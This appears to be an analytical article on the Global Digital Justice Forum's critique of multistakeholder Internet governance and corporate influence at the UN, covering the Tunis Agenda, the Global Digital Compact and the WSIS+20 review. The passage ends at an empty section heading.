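# The Global Digital Justice Forum's critique of multistakeholder digital governance and Big Tech influence

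## Who the Forum is and what it argues

The Global Digital Justice Forum is a coalition of civil society groups, mostly from the Global South, that campaigns at the United Nations over who should make the rules for the Internet, data and artificial intelligence. It criticises multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part in policymaking. The early Internet developed this way, and many governments and UN officials now regard the practice as the normal model for all digital policy, a view known as multistakeholderism. In multilateral governance, states decide among themselves, as they do in the UN General Assembly, with or without consulting anyone else. The Forum wants states to make public policy decisions. It argues that digital policymaking has given companies the same standing as governments, and that this has entrenched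 corporate power.

### Origins and membership

The Forum first appeared in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy organisation, serves as its secretariat. IT for Change's page *Global Digital Justice Forum* gives no founding date, but its oldest entry is a contribution to a preliminary UN consultation on 3 February 2023.

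A longer statement followed in April 2023, the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, in which the coalition named fifteen members. IT for Change, the Just Net Coalition and the Latin American Information Agency (ALAI) work on communication and Internet policy. Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era (DAWN) is a feminist network, and Public Services International is a federation of trade unions. The other ten are Campaign of Campaigns, Equidad, ETC Group, Global Policy Forum, GRESEA, Oxfam International, Social Watch, the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO), Third World Network and the Transnational Institute (TNI). Several of these, such as SOMO, TNI and GRESEA, are European organisations. The list opens with the word "including", so there may have been others, and the Forum does not call the fifteen its founders.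 The same names recur in the Internet Governance Forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), the record of a session that the Forum co-organised in Kyoto that October. (The Internet Governance Forum, or IGF, is a separate body: the UN's multistakeholder forum for discussing Internet policy.)

IT for Change, the Forum's secretariat, does much of the speaking for the coalition. All the speakers it names as representing the coalition at UN consultations in 2023 and 2024 were its own staff. The Forum says the 2023 submission came out of months of dialogue among its members and with communities in the Global South, so it would be wrong to treat the joint texts as one organisation's work. Still, IT for Change probably influenced them more than a list of fifteen equal names suggests.

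Others joined later. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, published *Inputs from the Global Digital Justice Forum to the Zero Draft* (2025) and described itself there as "part of" the coalition. It is less clear whether the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international Internet access and rights network, is a member. Neither of the 2023 lists includes it, although an APC adviser spoke at the Kyoto session. In March 2024 APC helped the Forum, IT for Change and Third World Network organise a strategy meeting in Penang, and in February 2025 it convened another with IT for Change in Johannesburg. In its 2025 account of the coalition, APC counts "dozens" of participating organisations without saying whether it is one of them. By then, more than 70 organisations had endorsed the Forum's May 2025 call to action, which is a weaker commitment than membership.

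APC also writes that civil society groups created the Forum to build a common agenda for the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society and for other UN digital processes. Judging by its activity, though, the Forum seems to have worked on the compact before the review. It was still active in 2026. Global Partners Digital's *Global Digital Rights Coalition* lists it among five civil society coalitions that wrote a joint report on the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

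### What governments agreed in Tunis

Much of the Forum's case rests on the *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), usually called the Tunis Agenda. Governments agreed on it in Tunis at the second meeting of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which had first met in Geneva in 2003. Paragraph 34 gives a working definition of Internet governance, in which governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", develop and apply the shared principles, rules and programmes that shape the Internet.

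The definition therefore includes companies, but what they may do depends on the phrase "respective roles", which paragraph 35 explains. Authority over Internet-related public policy is "the sovereign right of States". The private sector has an important role in the Internet's technical and economic development. Civil society also has an important role, "especially at community level". Intergovernmental organisations help to coordinate public policy, and international organisations help to develop technical standards and related policies.

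In paragraphs 68 to 71, the summit agreed that no government should have a larger part than any other in governing the Internet internationally, and that governments should consult all stakeholders when they develop public policy. To make this possible, it called for "enhanced cooperation", a process that would let governments carry out their responsibilities in international public policy on the Internet "on an equal footing". The process would not cover day-to-day technical work that had no bearing on public policy. It was to produce globally applicable principles for managing critical Internet resources, and the UN Secretary-General was to start it by the end of March 2006.

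Paragraph 72 separately provides for the IGF, which has a mandate to discuss policy, exchange information and, where appropriate, make recommendations. Under paragraph 77, it has no oversight function and cannot bind anyone. The Global Digital Justice Forum treats the two provisions as a package that gives everyone a place to talk and governments a process for making decisions.

The IGF began meeting in 2006, but enhanced cooperation has made much less progress. Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change blame the United States and "its Big Tech lobbies" for blocking it, and report that two working groups set up to pursue it disbanded without a resolution. Global Policy Forum, a member of the coalition, published their account in its *Global Digital Compact*, so the explanation comes from one party to the dispute.

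The Tunis Agenda fairly plainly supports the Forum's reading on who decides public policy. Paragraphs 35 and 68 give that job to governments and give everyone else a right to be consulted. But the same text recommends a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels" in coordinating the organisations concerned with Internet governance, and it credits the Internet's success to existing arrangements, in which the private sector leads daily operations. Enhanced cooperation was also supposed to involve all stakeholders in their respective roles. It is harder to determine where operations end and policy begins. A company that changes how it ranks posts makes an operational decision with large public consequences, and the 2005 division of labour does not specify who should have the final say over it.

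### Two meanings of "equal footing"

The phrase "equal footing" causes a lot of confusion here, because the Forum is for it in one sense and against it in another.

In paragraph 69, the phrase refers to equality among governments, so a small developing country should count for as much as the United States when states set international Internet policy. Governments' unequal standing was a grievance in 2005 and remains one for the Forum. It objects that the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the Internet's system of names, is still under US jurisdiction.

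The other sense is the equal-footing model, which puts companies and other non-state participants on a level with governments. In 2023 the Forum asked the UN to "unequivocally reject" this model, arguing that it had given Big Tech "an illegitimate seat at the policy table". The same submission calls for a strong and central role for civil society and social movements, so the Forum does not oppose all non-state participation.

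The Forum was more exact in October 2025, when it commented on a UN draft for the twenty-year review of WSIS in *Zero draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025). It kept the draft's praise of multistakeholder cooperation but repeatedly added the qualification "in their respective roles and responsibilities". It also asked member states to recognise that governments should lead in developing public policy, through consultation, and should do so on an equal footing with one another. On this view, companies can attend, speak and advise, but they should not have the same authority over the result as states. If the Forum is consistent, the same limit applies to civil society.

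To support the principle that roles should depend on the issue at hand, the Forum quotes the statement of NETmundial, a 2014 multistakeholder meeting in Brazil, but adds the word "only" in square brackets. The original sentence supports the Forum's case less than the altered one suggests, because NETmundial asked for a flexible interpretation of roles. Flexibility could keep companies out of decisions on taxation, for example, but it could equally give them a larger part in decisions on technical standards.

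### The argument against multistakeholderism

Bot Populi's *Rescuing our common agenda from the post-democratic abyss* explains the reasoning behind these positions at length. IT for Change's *Annual Report 2021-22* (2022) attributes the essay to Anita Gurumurthy and dates it 19 January 2022, a year before the coalition's first recorded activity. The essay is therefore Gurumurthy's own, and the Forum never adopted it as a joint position, though its main target is the one the coalition attacked in 2023. It responds to *Our Common Agenda*, the report in which the UN Secretary-General proposed a multistakeholder process leading to a Global Digital Compact.

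Gurumurthy argues that multistakeholder processes replace citizenship with a much weaker basis for having a say. In a democracy, people have a say because they belong to the community that the rules will govern, whereas in a multistakeholder process they need a professional, technical or financial interest in the subject. A company with money at risk qualifies immediately, while a person who merely has to live under the rules may have no recognised stake and no representative. The essay quotes the digital justice activist Michael Gurstein, for whom such decisions come from the governed only in the trivial sense that stakeholders are also people.

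One objection to Gurumurthy's point is that citizens do not vote in the General Assembly either. They act there through governments, some of which were not elected. According to the Internet Governance Forum's record of the Kyoto session, Helani Galpaya of the research organisation LIRNEasia criticised the multilateral system for failing to hold its member states to account for draconian digital laws. Gurumurthy's point still holds for governments that answer to their voters. For other governments, it needs a further argument for why a state's claim to speak for its people is better than anyone else's.

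The Bot Populi essay also argues that seating everyone in the same room creates a false impression of equality and "hides the workings of power". Unlike a small ministry or a farmers' union, a global technology company can send specialists to every meeting, pay for research and offer to build the infrastructure under discussion. Gurumurthy's examples include the Alliance for Affordable Internet, set up in 2013 with Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Intel alongside the US development agency and UN Women, and the Secretary-General's 2018 panel on digital cooperation, co-chaired by Jack Ma and Melinda Gates. The examples show that powerful people had prominent seats. They are weaker evidence of what those people changed, because the essay does not compare what the companies asked for with what was decided.

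The essay also criticizes voluntary standards, because unequal participants who must all agree will tend to settle for soft commitments. Gurumurthy sees hard questions about economic power being left either to the platforms' own ethical codes or to "a compact among unequals", without binding rules. The essay also accuses the big powers of having "hijacked" global policymaking and standard-setting on data and AI. Its examples are the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the G7's 2021 digital trade principles. Governments adopted both, so this criticism is of rich states that set norms for everybody else, which they can do without a multistakeholder process.

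The last step in the argument concerns poorer states, and the essay only implies it, though other critics state it outright. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly. If digital policy moves to forums where companies and well-funded organisations count as much as governments, a poor country gives up the one venue where it is formally equal to a rich one. *Multistakeholderism* (2023), a research paper from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues as its central thesis that multistakeholderism undermines multilateralism and limits developing countries' role in global governance. The paper carries the contact details of TNI, a Forum member, so it does not count as independent support.

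Representation is also unequal within civil society. At an IGF session in December 2021, Gurumurthy cited a study in which the United States had 294 civil society organisations present, and it took 95 other countries combined to match that number. If the figure is right, opening a process to non-state groups can widen the gap between North and South even when no company attends.

Defenders of open participation worry instead that states negotiating alone will leave out people whose knowledge they need. In *Opening Multilateralism* (2025), Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation in London, argues that involving stakeholders is good in itself because it makes decisions more open and inclusive, and that it also improves the results. It proposes expanding participation in multilateral bodies, which is somewhat different from the equal-footing model and, on paper, fairly close to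 what the Forum asks for. They still disagree about who should write the text after the consultation ends.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

The critique makes three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. The first is that companies have far more influence over digital policy than they should. The second is that the multistakeholder form produces this influence, rather than money, control of infrastructure or the backing of a powerful home government. The third is that moving decisions to states would reduce that influence.

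The Forum's claim about corporate influence is the easiest to make plausible. Its 2025 comments point to the UN's fourth Financing for Development conference, where by its account the private sector made up 40% of those attending and delegates pushed for private investment. Attendance is a crude but quantifiable measure of influence. However, this was a conference of states, which negotiated the outcome themselves. If companies were that prominent there, the multistakeholder form can hardly be the whole cause of their influence, and a return to multilateral governance would not be enough to curb it.

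The history of enhanced cooperation raises the same difficulty. If Gurumurthy and Chami are right that Washington and its technology lobbies blocked it, then corporate interests prevailed through a government, in a process meant for governments. In the Bot Populi essay, Gurumurthy concedes the general point that international law has long served rich countries and transnational corporations. The essay calls for a reformed, "people-centric" multilateralism, but this does not yet exist, so it cannot be tested. The cases that follow can only test the remedy claim against the multilateral system as it is.

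Independent research on multistakeholder bodies is thinner than either camp's confidence suggests. The most systematic work concerns ICANN, where the political scientists Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte led a survey. Scholte's team presented its design at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in 2019. According to the IGF's *Inclusion and legitimacy in multistakeholderism at ICANN* (2019), the researchers randomly selected more than 450 participants from ICANN's community and staff. They asked how these people viewed inclusive participation, how far they thought structural inequalities shaped influence within ICANN, and whether this affected its legitimacy. *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* reports a final sample of 467. In *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, Jongen and Scholte (2022) point out that theorists often treat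 inequality as a major source of injustice in world politics, but researchers had hardly examined how it affects the legitimacy of actual institutions.

*Legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* draws on two surveys whose results fit poorly with the Forum's critique. People rated ICANN's legitimacy about as highly as that of other global bodies, including multilateral ones, and sometimes more highly. Average ratings were consistent across regions, social groups and sectors such as business and civil society. If participants from poorer regions saw the equal-footing model as a fraud, their average ratings would probably have been noticeably lower. However, confidence fell with distance from the core of the organisation, roughly as critics who see it as a closed club would predict.

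The surveys bear only indirectly on the claim about corporate influence, because a person can think an institution legitimate while companies quietly get their way in it. They also sampled people who chose to take part in ICANN, which leaves out those who gave up or never came. And ICANN mostly deals with names and addresses, which is very different from taxing platforms or regulating AI. The surveys do undercut the assumption that people will automatically find a body of states more legitimate than a multistakeholder one. They don't show whether the form of governance affects how much influence companies have, since nobody compared corporate influence over the same decision under two different forms.

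Opinion outside these institutions may be closer to the Forum's. At the Kyoto session, Dennis Redeker of the University of Bremen presented findings from research in several countries on how the public saw the consultations on the compact. The Internet Governance Forum's record reports a consensus for less private-sector involvement in policymaking. These were early results, presented at an event the Forum had helped to organise, and they concern what people want, not whether companies in fact dominate.

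In the most useful independent work on the remedy, *From multistakeholderism to digital sovereignty*, Pohle and Santaniello (2024) observe that over the past decade many countries, including democracies that support the multistakeholder model, have adopted measures to strengthen state power over digital matters, often at odds with that model. So the Forum is no longer opposing a settled consensus. But a government that takes back control may use it against technology companies or to help its own, and Gurumurthy complains in her essay that most countries in the Global South are already turning to public-private partnerships to build their national digital infrastructure.

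## The Global Digital Compact and the earlier plan for a high-level body

Two years before the Forum appeared, several of its members campaigned together against a UN plan. In the 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a "strategic and empowered" High Level Multistakeholder Body attached to the IGF. It would address urgent issues, follow up on the IGF's discussions and pass policy recommendations to decision-making organisations. In *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020), the governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates sketched something like an executive committee, a small group including business leaders that would work alongside the Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which plans the IGF's annual meeting. They also asked for pledges of money, particularly from the private sector.

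### The open letter of March 2021

On 8 March 2021 the Just Net Coalition and fifteen other groups sent Guterres an open letter asking the UN to shelve the idea. ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance* gives the full text and reports that more than 170 groups had endorsed it by the next day. Seven of the sixteen original signatories, among them IT for Change, TNI and DAWN, are also on the Forum's 2023 list of members. Although the Forum did not write the letter, this overlap makes it a fair guide to the origins of the Forum's position.

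The signatories' main objection was that governments had never authorised a body that would grow out of the IGF and develop policy. They read the Tunis Agenda as the Forum later would, and noted that the General Assembly had since called for the IGF and enhanced cooperation to stay distinct. An official working group on improving the IGF had already considered and rejected many of the same features. The signatories did not object to companies sitting as equals on the Multistakeholder Advisory Group, because that group only plans the IGF's programme.

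Guterres wanted the high-level body to relay recommendations to decision-makers elsewhere, which suggests an advisory role. But the signatories expected its recommendations to become the global norm, because the body would be prominent and there was no intergovernmental body in the field.

The objection about private funding is weaker. The signatories wrote that the main proposal linked a seat on the body to financial support, with "more than a hint" of "pay to play". Their evidence is a sentence from a working group of the IGF's advisory group, which guessed that senior members would have more incentive to fund the IGF's secretariat but expressly added "without making this a requirement at all". The signatories had better grounds for expecting companies to provide much of the funding, given what Germany and the United Arab Emirates had asked of those companies.

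The UN was consulting on the plan at the time and received 84 contributions. According to the IGF's *Consultations on Paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021), governments' views ranged from strong opposition to strong support, and civil society and the technical community were also split. Only businesses came close to a common view, which was that the body should sit inside the existing advisory group. Many companies and associations suggested eight members, two from each stakeholder group.

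### The IGF Leadership Panel

Guterres went ahead with a separate body under another name. In November 2021 the IGF called for nominations to a Leadership Panel (IGF, 2021), which the IGF Multistakeholder Advisory Group treated as the high-level body from the roadmap. IT for Change and the Just Net Coalition, now joined by Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology, asked Guterres to reverse the decision. Writing for IT for Change, Parminder Jeet Singh (2021) argued in *Seeking roll back of the IGF Leadership Panel* that the UN had ignored its own consultation. A group of civil society networks tried to choose candidates but gave up for lack of eligible nominations, although its organisers said this was not a boycott.

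The Internet Society, which speaks for much of the technical community, also opposed the panel in 2021, partly because it shared IT for Change's fear of large companies. In *Calling for ISOC to not associate with the nomination process*, its chief executive, Andrew Sullivan (2021), warned of a "giant corporatist enclosure movement". He argued that when perhaps twenty firms dominate Internet traffic, governments are tempted to meet only with those firms and ignore everyone else, and that a panel of important people with a vague remit would come under pressure to help them do so.

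UN News' *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* (2022) announced ten members in August 2022. Vint Cerf, who helped design the Internet's basic protocols and worked for Google at the time, became chair, and the journalist Maria Ressa became vice-chair. The two private-sector seats went to Hatem Dowidar, head of the Emirati telecoms group e&, and Maria Fernanda Garza of the International Chamber of Commerce. The others were:

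- Alkesh Kumar Sharma and Karoline Edtstadler, from the Indian and Austrian governments
- Lise Fuhr, for the technical community
- 'Gbenga Sesan of the Paradigm Initiative, for civil society
- Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, and the Chinese academic Lan Xue, as at-large members

Host countries, the UN technology envoy and the chair of the advisory group have seats by virtue of their office. Appointments were for two years, but a later IGF list, which includes the 2025 host, has the same ten names.

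Companies therefore had a visible place on the panel but did not control it, and they did not get the arrangement they had asked for. Digital Watch's *Thematic Deep-Dive* describes the panel's job as advising and promoting the IGF, helping it raise money and carrying its results to other forums. During the talks on the Compact, the panel sent governments proposals and letters, much as others did. In one of these, Cerf, the panel's chair, and Roach, the advisory group's chair, asked for the IGF to have a role in reviewing the Compact. The panel had to ask governments for this, so it had not become the apex of global digital governance, as the signatories of 2021 had feared it would. It is unclear whether the signatories' campaign helped to limit the panel's role.

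### What the Forum wanted from the Compact

In its 2023 submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum rejected the equal-footing model and asked for a mechanism for enhanced cooperation separate from the IGF. It wanted ICANN to leave US jurisdiction and become an international entity "akin to the Red Cross", with immunity from national courts. It also wanted governments to write binding standards for interoperability, security and data protection into the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty, instead of relying on voluntary guidance.

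The submission also proposed a Digital Development Tax, which Guterres had also suggested. Dominant digital firms would have to pay into a fund for public digital infrastructure in developing countries. The money could come from taxes based on the firms' market share and from fees on the sale of domain names.

The Forum wanted states to have more power, but within limits. The same submission defends the right to encryption and condemns laws that make companies scan everyone's private messages. However, these protections would depend on the governments the Forum wanted to put in charge.

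In February 2024 the Global Digital Justice Forum (2024) told the diplomats leading the talks that the UN needed to clearly separate the roles and powers of the different participants. It warned that otherwise there would be a "corporate takeover" of multilateral policymaking. It also demanded a treaty process on digital human rights and binding global rules on data, and said an "empowered, coordinating agency" across the UN system was non-negotiable.

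The complaint about "laissez-faire multistakeholderism" came later and does not appear in a joint statement. A commentary on the fourth draft revision, published by Bot Populi (2024), uses the phrase for the belief that a public-interest consensus emerges automatically once everyone takes part. Nandini Chami of IT for Change used it in the same period. The commentary's practical criticism is that the draft did not explain who counts as a relevant stakeholder on a given issue, or how officials should weigh competing interests after hearing them. For example, the draft called for a working group on data governance without settling who would sit on it, so large technology companies could claim a place as easily as anyone else.

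### The exchange with the technical experts

On 1 July 2024, thirty-nine technical experts, including Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, published *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024). They all signed in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers or the standards bodies in which they worked. They warned that some proposals for the Compact "can be read to mandate more centralized governance", and complained that states were negotiating among themselves and had given everyone else only weak ways to take part.

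The experts did not identify the proposals. Lynch (2024), in *Who will control the internet?*, traced their letter partly to amendments from China and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. Both wanted governments at the UN to have a "leading role" in Internet governance. Others were more worried about the UN itself. Konstantinos Komaitis, a signatory, told Lynch that the technology envoy wanted to "seize control of the process".

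The experts base their case on how voluntary standards work. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium agree on standards by consensus, but no network has to adopt them. A protocol spreads when enough operators find it useful, so a government that wants easier surveillance, or a company that wants to lock out rivals, has to persuade people who can refuse. If states wrote binding standards instead, governments that already block parts of the Internet would help decide how everyone else's networks connect. David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, similarly told Lynch that the more the UN takes on, the more states will dominate technical decisions. Sullivan argued in 2021 that a system with no centre also gives large firms no single place to capture.

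This argument is strong for protocols, where the Internet's growth is good evidence for it, but much weaker for the rest of digital policy. A voluntary standard cannot tax a platform or make it protect its workers, and dominant companies are as free to refuse it as anyone else. The experts partly conceded this when they wrote that technical architecture cannot by itself solve abuse, misinformation or inequality, and that governments have to deal with many abuses.

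The Global Digital Justice Forum replied in August that the draft was already multistakeholder and followed WSIS principles, so talk of a government takeover was "misplaced and alarmist". It also argued that states had a duty to guarantee everyone a place in the digital economy, since the market had left half the world offline. It described the inclusive, bottom-up Internet governance praised by the experts as an aspiration, because participants had unequal power and a few platforms had already centralised the market.

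The Forum was right about the draft. The Forum quoted the third revision, but the second already said that governments would work with all other stakeholders "within their respective roles and responsibilities". "Half the world" is a little high, because the Bot Populi commentary cites research by the mobile industry association GSMA that implies about 43% were not using mobile Internet. Most of them lived in places with coverage, which still supports the Forum's argument because it suggests that building networks commercially does not make them affordable.

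But the reply defended the draft and left out the Forum's own programme. In 2023 the Forum had asked for binding technical standards in a treaty, which is very close to what the experts feared. The reply also didn't show how dissatisfied the Forum was with the draft. After assuring the experts that the draft was aligned with WSIS, the Forum told negotiators at a UN consultation on 22 August that the draft's faults included "sidestepping the WSIS mandate", according to IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024). Both claims can be true if the draft repeated the principles of 2005 without providing the mechanism.

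Bot Populi (2024) also published comments by individual Forum members, with an introduction that accused Cerf of "backtracking" because he and Roach had welcomed much of the third revision in a letter of 19 August. But they wrote the letter on behalf of the IGF, about a later draft than the one Cerf had criticised in July. They also objected in the letter to the possibility of a parallel track of UN digital processes outside WSIS (IGF, 2024), so Cerf was still worried about new central structures.

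### What governments adopted

Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider political declaration. The Compact is not a treaty and does not legally bind them.

The Forum got some of the wording it wanted on the equal-footing model. The zero draft referred to "respective mandates, functions and competencies". The adopted text, as quoted by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, uses the phrase from Tunis, "respective roles and responsibilities". Negotiators also added "As Governments" to the sentence about working with others. But the Compact does not reject the equal-footing model, and the same paragraph says that cooperation "will be multi-stakeholder". Defenders of the existing system also gained a word. The third revision called Internet governance global in nature, and the final version calls it "global and multi-stakeholder".

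The Forum got less of what it wanted on enhanced cooperation. The Compact reaffirms the commitment made in Tunis but creates no mechanism to carry it out, and the dispute moved to the twenty-year review of WSIS. The Compact also leaves ICANN's legal status unchanged. It contains no binding technical standards and no instruction to revise the telecommunication treaty.

The Compact does not include a Digital Development Tax either. It proposes using blended finance, a mix of public and private money, to connect people who are still offline. The Forum raised the tax again during the WSIS review, in *No digital justice without fiscal justice*. The Forum had also wanted binding rules on data, but governments asked a UN commission to set up a working group to hold a multistakeholder dialogue and report to the General Assembly.

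### Companies, states and the result

Every demand that would have cost technology companies money or bound them by treaty failed. Corporate capture would explain this, but so would the need for almost every state to agree.

The Compact matched only some of what companies asked for. At the consultation on 22 August, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology and telecoms companies, welcomed the draft's support for cross-border data flows and its gradual approach to data governance. CCIA (2024) also warned against new governance bodies that might duplicate existing ones, naming the proposed scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. The Compact kept the support for data flows but created both AI bodies. The data-flow language does not prove that companies influenced the text, because the G20 governments had endorsed similar language in Osaka in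 2019.

Disagreement between states would help explain why the Compact repeats the promise of enhanced cooperation without acting on it. Lynch reported in July that China, Russia and the United States had all rejected the draft, for different reasons. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), more than ten states broke the silence procedure, under which a text stands unless someone objects by a deadline. Russia then proposed a late amendment to the whole pact. In such a negotiation, language that everyone accepted in 2005 is the easiest to keep.

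The states that pushed hardest for government leadership may also have hurt the Forum's case. The Group of 77 includes Cuba, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Even without lobbying by technology companies, Western governments would have distrusted a larger role for these states, and the United States would have wanted ICANN to stay under American law.

Lobbying could have shaped national positions before the diplomats met, and the published drafts would not show it. The missing tax is the most plausible example. Guterres had supported the idea, and it would have fallen on a small number of very large firms with strong reason to oppose it. But most of those firms are American, and the US government has its own reasons to oppose an international fund that taxes them.

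## The twenty-year review of the World Summit and the future of the Internet Governance Forum

The Compact left the dispute over enhanced cooperation to the twenty-year review of WSIS, where governments also had to decide whether to renew the IGF. The Forum wanted to keep the IGF as a place for discussion and to give governments a separate place to work on public policy. The review, which ended on 17 December 2025, made the IGF permanent but created no new process for governments.

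### Silicon Valley and Washington

On 31 May 2024, while diplomats were still negotiating the Compact, the Global Digital Justice Forum (2024) asked governments at a WSIS conference to implement the Tunis Agenda "in full". By then it described itself as a coalition of more than 30 organisations. It accepted what it called the "much-vaunted multistakeholder principle", provided that people at the margins got a real hearing and that checks and balances, which it did not specify, prevented corporate capture. It also rejected both "state repression and excess" and "mercantile greed", and reminded governments of Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about surveillance.

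In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to the White House, *The Johannesburg Communiqué for a Just Digital Future* condemned a "Broligarchy" of a few Silicon Valley companies working closely with his administration (Global Digital Justice Forum, 2025). It described the line between political and economic power as now "completely blurred". The communiqué, a one-page appeal for signatures, gives no examples of firms and officials working together. It asks governments to curb the monopolistic powers of corporations, but it also rejects a digital order dictated by "corporate greed and state control".

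This diagnosis makes the Forum's remedy harder to defend. If the firms and the US government act as one, American diplomats will represent the firms' interests in talks between states. The Forum could reply that the United States would at least be one state among 193 and would have to defend those interests openly. That is a real advantage when the General Assembly votes, but a much smaller one when governments want consensus, as they did in this review, because a powerful state can then hold up the text.

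### A forum that confronts the powerful

In mid-2025 the UN consulted on the Elements Paper, an outline of the review's outcome. In *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations*, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to renew the IGF's mandate and fund it properly, so that people from developing countries and underrepresented communities could take part. This request is consistent with the group's criticism of multistakeholderism, since the IGF discusses policy but doesn't make it.

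The Forum criticised the quality of the discussion. It wanted the IGF to go beyond a "checkbox approach to multistakeholderism", presumably meaning the practice of inviting someone from each group and treating that as enough. It also wanted social movements to be able to use the IGF to "challenge the political and economic hegemony of powerful actors" and to demand accountability from states as well as companies. Apart from funding, its main practical suggestion was that organisers leave room for minority views when choosing sessions for the annual meeting.

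In the same input, the Forum wanted the review to recognise that each state has a duty to protect people against human rights abuses by its own technology companies, including abuses abroad. In its view, urging companies to respect the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard, had not worked.

### The edits of October 2025

The United Nations' *Zero Draft*, the first full negotiating text, already made the IGF permanent, and the Forum proposed no change to that paragraph. Its comments of 3 October concentrated on the roles of governments and other stakeholders. The table compares its main proposed additions on Internet governance with the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), the resolution that ended the review.

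| Zero Draft paragraph | What the Forum added | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 103, the definition of Internet governance | "and responsibilities" after "respective roles" | "respective roles" only (paragraph 88) |
| 104, how the Internet should be managed | Fair distribution of resources, access for all, stability and multilingualism | None of these additions (paragraph 91) |
| 108, enhanced cooperation | A statement that enhanced cooperation is distinct from the IGF and complements it | A general commitment to the Tunis provisions, without the statement (paragraph 91) |
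| 109, the earlier working group on enhanced cooperation | A standing agenda item for governments to discuss Internet policy | A reference to the working group, without the agenda item (paragraph 92) |
| 120, multistakeholder participation | Roles and responsibilities defined issue by issue | "within their respective roles and responsibilities", without "issue by issue" (paragraph 105) |
| 121, equality between states | The Tunis language on governments' equal role and on their developing policy in consultation with others | The principle of sovereign equality only (paragraph 4) |

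The Global Digital Justice Forum's additions to paragraphs 104 and 121 of the Zero Draft would have restored language from the Tunis Agenda, but its edit to paragraph 103 would have changed the Tunis definition, which the draft had reproduced correctly. The Forum itself quoted the original, shorter wording when it explained its edit to paragraph 109. The longer wording suits the Forum better because paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda, which reserves public policy to states, concerns each group's responsibilities.

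The standing agenda item would have had the most practical effect. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body of governments, reviews progress on WSIS at its annual session. A fixed place on its agenda would have given governments a yearly discussion of Internet policy without creating a new institution. The Forum argued that governments needed this annual discussion because big data and generative AI keep raising new policy issues. It also asked for a second standing item on data and AI governance. Both requests were more modest than its 2023 demand for a separate mechanism for enhanced cooperation.

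Paragraph 104 of the Zero Draft also contained a sentence rejecting "state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures". Governments left that sentence out of the Internet governance section they adopted. The UN wrote the sentence, so it does not count as the Forum's own rejection of state control. The Forum edited the paragraph, but its stated reason was to adopt the language of the Tunis Agenda. The Forum's 2024 statement and the Johannesburg Communiqué are much better evidence that it distrusts states as well as companies.

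### Companies at Seville and donors to the IGF

The Forum justified defining roles issue by issue by warning that companies could capture multistakeholder processes. It cited the 2025 Financing for Development conference in Seville, where 40% of attendees came from the private sector. The figure comes from Phenomenal World's *The Private Sector at Seville* (2025), an article published during the conference. It puts private-sector attendance at 6,000 out of 15,000, six times the number of people invited from civil society groups.

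Two other accounts support parts of this, but neither confirms the 6,000. SDSN's *Financing for Development*, from a UN network for sustainable development, also gives a total of around 15,000. The news agency IPS's *Financing for Whom?* (2025) counts over 1,000 civil society leaders, which roughly fits the ratio.

Even an accurate headcount would show only who attended. It would count a banker who came for one of the more than 100 panel events the same as an official negotiating for a government. A large business presence does give companies more chances to meet officials and may influence what people discuss. The Forum found the conference's push for private investment unsurprising, but Phenomenal World traces that push to a doctrine popularised by the World Bank and already current at the previous conference in 2015. The emphasis on private money may have attracted the companies rather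 than resulted from their presence.

The restrictions on civil society are better evidence of unequal treatment, because a company can have an advantage without outnumbering its critics if the organisers keep those critics out. IPS reports that civil society groups met an "unprecedented wave of restrictions and lack of access", and the Forum cites allegations that campaign materials were among the items confiscated.

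Seville is weak evidence about the IGF, though, because the IGF has a different subject and no treaty or declaration to negotiate. A breakdown of the IGF's own participants and donors would test the Forum's claim much better. In the resolution, governments acknowledged that people from developing countries and underrepresented groups need to participate more effectively in Internet governance. This suggests an imbalance between regions, but it doesn't show that companies dominate.

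Funding is another possible source of influence. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, the Internet Society told the General Assembly that it was a "long-standing funder" of the IGF. The Internet Society is a non-profit, but it has a strong interest in the multistakeholder model and helps pay for the forum where people debate it.

The resolution should reduce this dependence. It promises the IGF's secretariat stable staffing and resources under UN budgetary procedures. UN officials estimated an initial cost of about $1.4 million, including six posts. This gives the Forum much of the funding it asked for and eases a long-standing concern that companies could buy influence. But the officials warned that the UN could do the work only if it had enough cash.

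### What governments adopted

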